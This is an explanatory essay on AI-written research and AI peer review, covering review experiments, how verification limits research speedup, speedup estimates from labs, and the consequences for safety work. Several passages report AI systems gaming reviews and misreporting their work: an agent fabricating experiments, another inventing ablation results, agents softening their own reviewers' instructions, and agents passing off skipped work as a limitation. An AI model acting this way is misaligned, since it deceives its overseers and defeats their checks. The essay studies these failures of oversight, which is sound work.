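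The system read each paper in separate passes for its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference, in which a language model had planted errors, one per test. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error. Over 783 tests, the full system found 64% of the errors, while a model given a single prompt asking for a review found 43%. This suggests that a model overlooks many errors it could find if it had to search for each kind separately.

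The full system found about 76% of errors in correctness and 75% of errors in how a paper evaluated its method, but only 45% of errors about the paper's significance. Only AI systems reviewed the altered papers, so the test can't show whether people would have done better. It also doesn't count false alarms, and it can't include errors that the model used to plant them would never produce.

The organisers also surveyed authors and committee members, and received 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest gap was for spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical mistakes and giving unhelpful advice. People chose whether to respond, so the sample may not be representative. The AI reviews also gave no scores, so authors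 had less reason to resent them, which may help explain why authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did.

About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had raised a concern that a person would have had trouble finding, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. It seems to have been most useful on the more clear-cut parts of reviewing. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-5 and may be closer to human reviewers on the other parts.

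At *Organization Science*, some reviewers began using AI without any such system. By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews showed some AI writing. The editors compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing were harder to read and discussed theory more and data less. AI-heavy reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. In *AI is flooding peer review*, Cohen quotes one of the editors, Claudine Gartenberg, as saying that editors read these reviews rather than identifying them as AI and throwing them out, but that the reviews did not inform their decisions.

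AAAI's more elaborate system may explain its better experience, although nobody has shown that the AI reviews improved its decisions either. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Some academics still expect AI to help journals more than it hurts them. A reply to the editors, published by the business school EDHEC, describes how miserable it was to review a largely AI-generated paper that plagiarised earlier work, but argues that AI is part of the solution. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, proposes adding AI to the review process and models when this would relieve the strain.

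### Reviewers that a good write-up can fool

An AI reviewer may find planted errors and still approve fabricated research. *BadScientist* (2025) describes a test in which an AI agent wrote papers about experiments it had never run, using various tricks to make them convincing. Three OpenAI models from 2025 reviewed the papers, with an acceptance threshold set using data from the ICLR 2025 conference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that the fabricated papers reached acceptance rates of up to 82%. Some of the reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it.

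The 82% comes from the most successful setting in a simulation, and no real conference accepted these papers. The agent was also trying to deceive, unlike ordinary research assistants. But the AI writing a draft for Jr. AI Scientist raised its score in much the same way, by inventing ablation results after an AI reviewer asked for more of them.

Ryan Greenblatt used AI reviewers in his long projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that a separate copy of the model, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions of the work, gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In his post for Redwood Research, he also lists four recurring problems:

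- When an agent starts its own reviewers, it sometimes gives them instructions that lead to a much milder review.
- An agent's write-up sometimes persuades reviewers that it has achieved something when it hasn't. Occasionally this worked even on a reviewer with instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- Reviewers' ratings can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat and exaggerate achieve less but look better.
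- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

An AI reviewer can be worse than none if it rates cheating above honest work. Suppose two of ten agents cheat on a task and get the highest ratings. A researcher who picks a result at random has a 20% chance of getting one produced by cheating, but a researcher who picks the top-rated result will always get one.

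Greenblatt blames both the reviewers, which are surprisingly gullible, and the agents, which exaggerate. An agent that has skipped part of its task may call the missing part future work or a documented limitation, and the reviewer often accepts this. The same agent responds much more readily when a human user merely hints that something needs doing. These are one researcher's impressions of models from late 2025 and early 2026, and he gives no failure rates. Still, they show that a lab can't assume one AI's approval of another's work is a real check.

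### Why a second model may miss the same errors

Better instructions can't help an AI reviewer catch an error it doesn't recognise. In the lie-detector example, the assistant collected lies under one set of instructions and honest answers under another, perhaps because published studies had done the same. A reviewing model that learned from those studies may fail to flag the design.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects repeated review. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 errors and one reviewer catches 64 of them. If a second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first one's, it will catch 64% of the remaining 36. But the first reviewer could also catch 64 errors if no reviewer of this kind ever notices 20 of the 100 and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 80.

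| Number of AI reviewers | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left if the reviewers share 20 blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 13 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 |

A single review can't show whether two reviewers' misses are unrelated or come from shared blind spots. A lab could find out by planting errors and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches. Of the 36 errors the first reviewer missed, the second should catch about 23 if their misses are unrelated and about 13 if they share blind spots. More checks of the same kind soon stop adding anything, as with safety papers that share an assumption.

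Besides using another company's model as the second reviewer, a lab can change what the reviewer sees. It could provide the original question, the raw data and the code, and have the reviewer reach its own conclusion before reading the author's, so that a persuasive write-up is less likely to mislead it. A person or a fixed program should write the reviewer's instructions, so that the agent under review can't ask for leniency. The instructions should also list known ways to cheat.

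None of this removes a belief that both models hold, but an experiment can, because its result doesn't depend on what either model expects. A reviewer that collected lies and honest answers under the same instruction would see the probe's score collapse, even if it had thought the original design was fine. It would still need a reason to run that test, such as a rule that every reviewer must try to reproduce the main result under changed conditions. People can also add some independence, since AAAI's committee members thought human and AI reviewers overlooked different things. They are less help with mistakes that the whole field shares, because the models learned those from people.

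### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Even a good AI reviewer may become less useful as authors learn what it rewards. In a model of this process by Liu and colleagues, authors choose between ambitious research and papers designed mainly to get accepted, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on signals of quality that are quick to assess. Both groups gradually switch to whichever choice benefits them more.

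With invented numbers, suppose that an acceptance is worth ten weeks' work to an author, an ambitious paper takes three weeks and a quick one takes one week. Careful reviewers accept 50% of ambitious papers and 20% of quick ones. Reviewers who take shortcuts accept 30% and 50%. The author's average gain, in weeks of work, is then:

| | Ambitious paper | Quick paper |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers are careful | 2 | 1 |
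| All reviewers take shortcuts | 0 | 4 |

Authors benefit equally from the two kinds of paper when 20% of reviews are shortcuts, and benefit more from quick papers above that level. If AI cuts the work for a quick paper from one week to half a week, the threshold falls to 10%. Authors in a field where 15% of reviews are shortcuts would then benefit more from quick papers, even if no reviewer changed behaviour.

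Reviewers also have a threshold for taking shortcuts. Suppose they would work up to six extra hours a month to review carefully. Shortcuts save them four hours a month when every paper is ambitious and nine when every paper is quick, because there are then more papers to read. If the time saved rises in proportion to the share of authors who write quick papers, reviewers gain by taking shortcuts once that share exceeds 40%.

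If authors and reviewers both start below their thresholds, ambitious work and careful review reinforce each other, but if both start above, quick papers and shortcuts reinforce each other instead. When only one group is past its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on how fast each group adapts. A field stuck in the bad state can keep publishing as many papers as ever, and an author or reviewer who reforms alone ends up worse off. Liu and colleagues find that temporary support for careful review could have a lasting effect if it moves the field back across the boundary between the two states, but that a partial reform may fail.

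Liu and colleagues use the model to show how such a trap could arise, not to forecast what will happen at any particular conference. At *Organization Science*, one part of the loop seems to be missing. AI has brought in more papers and reviewers are using it to save time, but heavily AI-written papers are not accepted more often, and AI-heavy reviews do not sway the editors. As long as that remains true, authors gain little from writing for a careless reviewer. A field can also break the loop by finding more reviewers or making its claims easier to check, as mathematicians do when they ask for a proof in Lean.

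### A journal and a lab

Journals receive many of their excess submissions because researchers need papers to advance their careers. An AI agent inside a company has no career, and the company decides how much it writes. A manager who receives sixty reports overnight can ask for ten next time and require complete logs and code with each one. arXiv can't do the same without holding back honest authors. The company can also pay its reviewers, and if it trains its own models, it can try to train them out of bad habits. Volume alone is therefore a weaker objection to automated research inside a company than the experience of journals might suggest.

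Some of the same pressure exists when AI agents do the research. Training that rewards apparent success can affect agents much as ambition affects people, and one of the agents at Arcadia Impact submitted near-duplicates partly because it was competing with the others. The company's staff also have careers and deadlines. A safety team may also actually need many studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect that it will have to rule out more kinds of misbehaviour as models improve.

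A lab also lacks two advantages that conferences and journals have. When 75,000 people write papers for a conference, many of them can also review, which is how AAAI was able to expand its committee so quickly. A lab that adds a thousand agents gains no human reviewers. The second advantage is being able to reject most papers. *Organization Science* rejects about 84% of the papers it receives and risks little if some of them were good. A safety team that has to assess a particular model by a particular date can't wait for better reports, and will have to rely on some of those it already has.

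## How much speedup survives the cost of checking?

AI can now write a research report for a few dollars, so the pace of research depends largely on how long people take to find the reports they can use. The useful speedup is the number of sound results people produce per hour of their own work with AI, divided by the number they produce per hour without it.

Suppose a researcher needs *H* hours to do a study by hand and *V* hours to check one that an AI has done, and that a share *s* of the AI's studies are sound. If the AI's work takes no human time, the researcher has to check 1/*s* studies on average to find a sound one, which takes *V*/*s* hours. Doing the study by hand takes *H* hours, so

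useful speedup = *H* × *s* ÷ *V*.

In this example, a researcher needs 40 hours to produce a result by hand and 4 hours to check one produced by an AI. If half of the AI's results are sound, the researcher gets sound results 5 times as fast as by hand. If only 10% are sound, the AI saves no time, and if 5% are sound, the researcher works half as fast as by hand.

| Sound share | Check takes 1 hour | Check takes 4 hours | Check takes 20 hours |
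|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 times | 5 times | 1 (no gain) |
| 10% | 4 times | 1 (no gain) | 0.2 times |
| 5% | 2 times | 0.5 times | 0.1 times |

The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions, and it treats a flawed study as worthless even though a reviewer could often repair it. It also assumes that the check catches every flaw and that the researcher's own studies are always sound. If only 80% of those studies were sound, every figure in the table would be 25% higher.

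OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on its staff's use of coding agents, reports success rates that give a rough idea of *s*. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. For a three-hour task, the middle of the first range, the break-even checking time therefore rose from 41 minutes to 83. For a six-hour task, the middle of the second, it rose from 47 minutes to just over two hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The rates also vary by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

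### Filtering before anyone reads

A lab can raise the sound share by having another AI or an automatic test throw out bad work before people check it. Suppose this filter passes 90% of sound studies and 10% of flawed ones. If the sound share is 5%, a batch of 1,000 studies contains 50 sound ones and 950 flawed ones, and the filter passes 45 sound ones and 95 flawed ones. People then spend 560 hours checking those 140 studies and find the 45 sound ones, which would have taken 1,800 hours to produce by hand. That is 3.2 times the pace of working by hand, whereas checking all 1,000 studies would have halved that pace. The filter also discards five sound studies, but that hardly matters when generating another thousand studies costs almost nothing. Google DeepMind's AI checker similarly cut 700 attempts at Erdős problems to 212.

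So far, the people have caught all 95 remaining flaws. If they miss some, flawed studies get accepted too:

| Flaws that people miss | Sound studies accepted | Flawed studies accepted | Flawed share of accepted work | Accepted studies per hour, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 | 0% | 3.2 times |
| 20% | 45 | 19 | 30% | 4.6 times |
| 80% | 45 | 76 | 63% | 8.6 times |

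People could plausibly miss as many as 80% because the filter has already removed the flaws that are easy to recognise. If people and the filter tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, people will also miss most of those that are left. The useful speedup is 3.2 times in every row, but a lab that measured speedup by counting accepted studies would report a higher figure if its checking were worse. It might then conclude that it could check less.

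Doubling the checking time to eight hours per study would cut the speedup to 1.6 times. That could be worthwhile if the extra hours exposed most of the remaining flaws, but it wouldn't be if the reviewers had missed them because of a false belief, which they would still hold after eight hours.

### When one part of the work gets no faster

Suppose checking takes a fifth of a project and never gets any faster. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a fifth of the original time, so the whole could not go more than 5 times as fast. If AI does the other four fifths *k* times as fast, then

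speedup = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *k*).

The overall speedup is 3.6 when *k* is 10 and only 4.8 when *k* is 100. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Once the AI is ten times faster, checking takes up 71% of the total time, so speeding up the AI further helps much less than speeding up the checks. Making the checks twice as fast would raise the limit on the overall speedup from 5 to 10.

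The limit drops to 2.5 if half the AI's attempts are flawed and people have to check each attempt from the beginning, because they then do two checks for every sound result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned of a similar problem in its own research, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

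### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on the same idea. In it, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human attention and on how long people have to wait to see what happens. The range of work that agents can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work, to which the table adds examples from research:

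| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": a proof in Lean | "Runaway Risk Zone": a long argument that the next AI system is safe |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone": a delicate laboratory procedure with a clear result | "Pure Tacit Zone": choosing a research programme that may take decades to pay off |

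Agents can produce as much work as anyone wants, but only checked work reliably adds value, so human checking limits growth. Catalini and colleagues write that even if AI did 99% of the work, the last 1% of human oversight would still be a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, though, a fixed 1% allows a speedup of up to a hundredfold, so the size of the human share matters far more than whether there is one.

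The model also explains why people may stop checking. Suppose a sound report saves a team ten hours of work, a flawed one wastes five hours of the team's time, and 80% of reports are sound. If checking takes four hours and catches every flaw, a checked report is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 hours on average. An unchecked report is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 hours, so the team does better without checking. But if a flawed report also wastes 45 hours of other people's time, the total value of an unchecked report is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 hours, so skipping the check helps the team but leaves everyone together worse off. Catalini and colleagues call this harm to people outside the decision a "Trojan Horse" externality.

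Better AI makes it more tempting to skip checks. If 95% of reports are sound, a four-hour check saves the team only a quarter of an hour on average, so skipping it may be right for ordinary work. But skipping checks is a bad rule for reports that could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify a long check.

Checkers may also become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so companies that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues also warn against filling the gap with AI checkers, because these can share blind spots with the AI whose work they check.

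### Does checking have to stay expensive?

The model holds only if checking research continues to take much more work than doing it, which is already false for some research. Lean can check a proof using only some computing time. Anthropic's research agents worked on problems where a score could rank hundreds of methods. OpenAI's agents are better at monitoring training runs, which is a kind of checking, than at most of the programming in the company's breakdown.

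Catalini and colleagues allow for some of this. They want tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, simulated practice that trains experts faster, and AI systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is checking them well.

The speedup can grow even when checks get longer. Suppose AI moves from 40-hour studies, which take 4 hours to check, to 400-hour projects, which take 20. Each check is five times as long, but *H* ÷ *V* has doubled from 10 to 20. The same may well be true of larger sudokus or longer proofs. Carlsmith's argument for starting with experimental research relies on finding plenty of such work.

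Open-ended research looks less promising. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers wrote down the questions from their two unpublished AI papers and frontier agents tried to answer them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of credits and computing. The researchers then reviewed the two resulting papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or made-up data. The agents' own AI reviews had found many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

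The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. Rejecting the papers must have taken much less time, so 100 hours is too high a value for *V*. It is closer to the time needed to find out whether anything in a failed project is worth keeping. The sample was also only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

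The original authors could judge the papers because they had spent months on the same questions. If a lab needs that expertise for every check, it loses much of the speedup. Google DeepMind's team had similar trouble with the literature on Erdős problems. Catalini and colleagues' assumption fits this work much better than proofs or benchmark scores.

### Developers with and without AI

The cleanest measurements of speed come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its trials, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers recorded how long each task took, so the times should include any checking they did.

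In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed away. The lower pay rate, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and those running several agents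 at once couldn't say how long each task had taken.

The first result is still a useful warning that AI can slow a programmer down even when it produces code quickly, but it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Neither trial can separate the time spent checking from other added time, such as time spent writing prompts or waiting for an agent.

Passing tests is also a poor substitute for a proper check. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark (summarised in METR's *Notes*). If tests are the filter, about half of the changes that pass are sound, and someone still has to work out which ones.

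### Scientists save time and build up backlogs

In *AI in Science*, a September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 637 scientists in the United States and Britain reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Doing a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours would be a speedup of about 1.2 times.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. This fits Amdahl's law. But a laboratory could also build up a backlog because it lacks equipment or money, and people's estimates of their own time savings are often unreliable.

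In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand counted results in a large set of arXiv papers and found a similar pattern. Output per author had risen since November 2022, mostly because papers had more coauthors. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and the error rate in mathematical theorems had not fallen. Brand published this in June, so it doesn't cover the most recent models.

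### Speedups inside AI companies

AI companies have the best tools and the strongest reasons to use them, but their accounts of the speedup disagree. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said in an interview covered by The News International at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. A general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though the index may have been slow to reflect a recent change.

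At OpenAI, use of agents has grown much faster than any measure of progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher ran 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times the May figure. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

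OpenAI also tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's score had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate, but the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Work that agents did in October may also show up only in later models.

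OpenAI's staff value the agents more highly than that. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's alignment managers answered 10 to 25% in January, which implies 1.1 to 1.3 times.

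METR's largest estimate concerns Anthropic, whose internal data METR staff studied for 11 weeks before publishing their findings in November 2026. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall best guess was a speedup of about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Counting only that part gives a speedup of roughly 1.8 times.

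Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation for the speedup. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have got the same boost from this training a year later.

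Other people found METR's estimate surprisingly high. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who had documented much bad work by Claude, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, AI helped a great deal while still producing the sort of flaws Greenblatt described.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a person can speed up without the company speeding up as much. If 45% of the work that determines Anthropic's progress had got no faster, a 12-fold speedup on the rest would make the company only about twice as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) is about 2. That 45% could be checking, but waiting for experiments to run would have the same effect.

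| Who | Evidence | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | Randomised trial | 0.84 times |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | Randomised trial, probably too low | 1.2 times (0.9 to 1.6) |
| New developers, late 2025 | Randomised trial, probably too low | 1.04 times (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Scientists, 2026 | Own estimates of hours saved | About 1.2 times |
| OpenAI's research staff, 2026 | Headcount they would give up | About 1.7 times |
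| OpenAI's models, since August 2025 | Benchmark index, all causes | About 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's models, since October 2025 | Benchmark index, all causes | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | Informal polls | About 12 times |

None of these figures strictly measures useful speedup, because nobody counted how many of the results were sound. Apart from the staff polls, they are all far below what the growth in AI output alone would suggest. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa made a similar adjustment to that figure, estimating that it implied an uplift of a little over 2 times for each researcher.

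### A sevenfold acceleration

One measurement seems to show a much larger change. When developers first train a language model, they track its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

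AI probably did not cause most of the acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. He also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

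A slow start makes the later ratio look larger. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about later training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The small amount of test text and a change in how the models split text into pieces may also have distorted the curve.

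The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research, though it is a good example of an easy check. A researcher with a new pretraining idea can train a model, measure its loss and see whether the idea worked.

### Is progress faster where success is easy to measure?

If checking is the main limit, AI should help most in fields where checking takes little effort. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this pattern in public records of discoveries.

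Reports of security flaws are often easy to confirm, and they fit the prediction well. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers actually use has grown much more slowly, so the extra discoveries may matter less on average.

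Mathematics had also sped up by August, though METR found this harder to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. In November, Pachocki called the recent acceleration in mathematics unprecedented.

METR examined seven optimisation problems with long records of improvement, including chess software, data compression and the time it takes to train a small language model. Anyone can measure an improvement on these problems or check a proof of one, yet none showed a clear acceleration, even where AI had set some of the records.

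METR's experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reduce training time, show that an easy check doesn't help if the AI has few good ideas to check. Six AI models each spent up to $10,000 trying to improve a program that people had already made very fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1%, so even the better models were expensive. Newer models may do better.

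METR suggests other reasons for the uneven progress. People have spent a lot of money searching for security flaws, AI may find some kinds of problem easier than others, and companies may keep their best optimisations secret. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the prediction, in which easy checking makes a large speedup possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Easy checking also makes a speedup easier to see. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases them towards clear-cut work. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. If nobody can score a field's results, the field may be moving faster or slower than anyone realises.

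### The consequences for safety research

Work on AI capabilities has loss curves and benchmarks. Some safety research also has scores, such as the ones Anthropic's agents improved, but an overall safety assessment has none. Even a modest difference in the mix of tasks can change the speedup a lot.

Suppose AI makes crisp tasks 10 times as fast and doesn't help with fuzzy ones. If crisp tasks take up 90% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research, capabilities research goes 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.1)) and safety research 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)), so safety research falls behind despite the speedup. These shares are invented, and capabilities research may contain more fuzzy work than this, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, which OpenAI's researchers still think they do better than AI.

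Nobody has measured how much of the speedup remains after checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep up. It proposes metrics to track both.

Accounts from OpenAI's staff offer slight evidence that AI contributes more ideas to pretraining than to safety monitoring or later stages of training. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, described developing ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on safety monitoring or later stages of training attributed every main idea to people. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but he thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough for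 developers to use the full acceleration that may be possible in pretraining. He says an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

A company can partly make up for a slower speedup by assigning more people. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers. In the invented example, safety research would need about 2.9 times as many people to keep its old pace relative to capabilities. The company could also hold capabilities research back until the safety work caught up. Pachocki proposes something close to this. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that none would cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.
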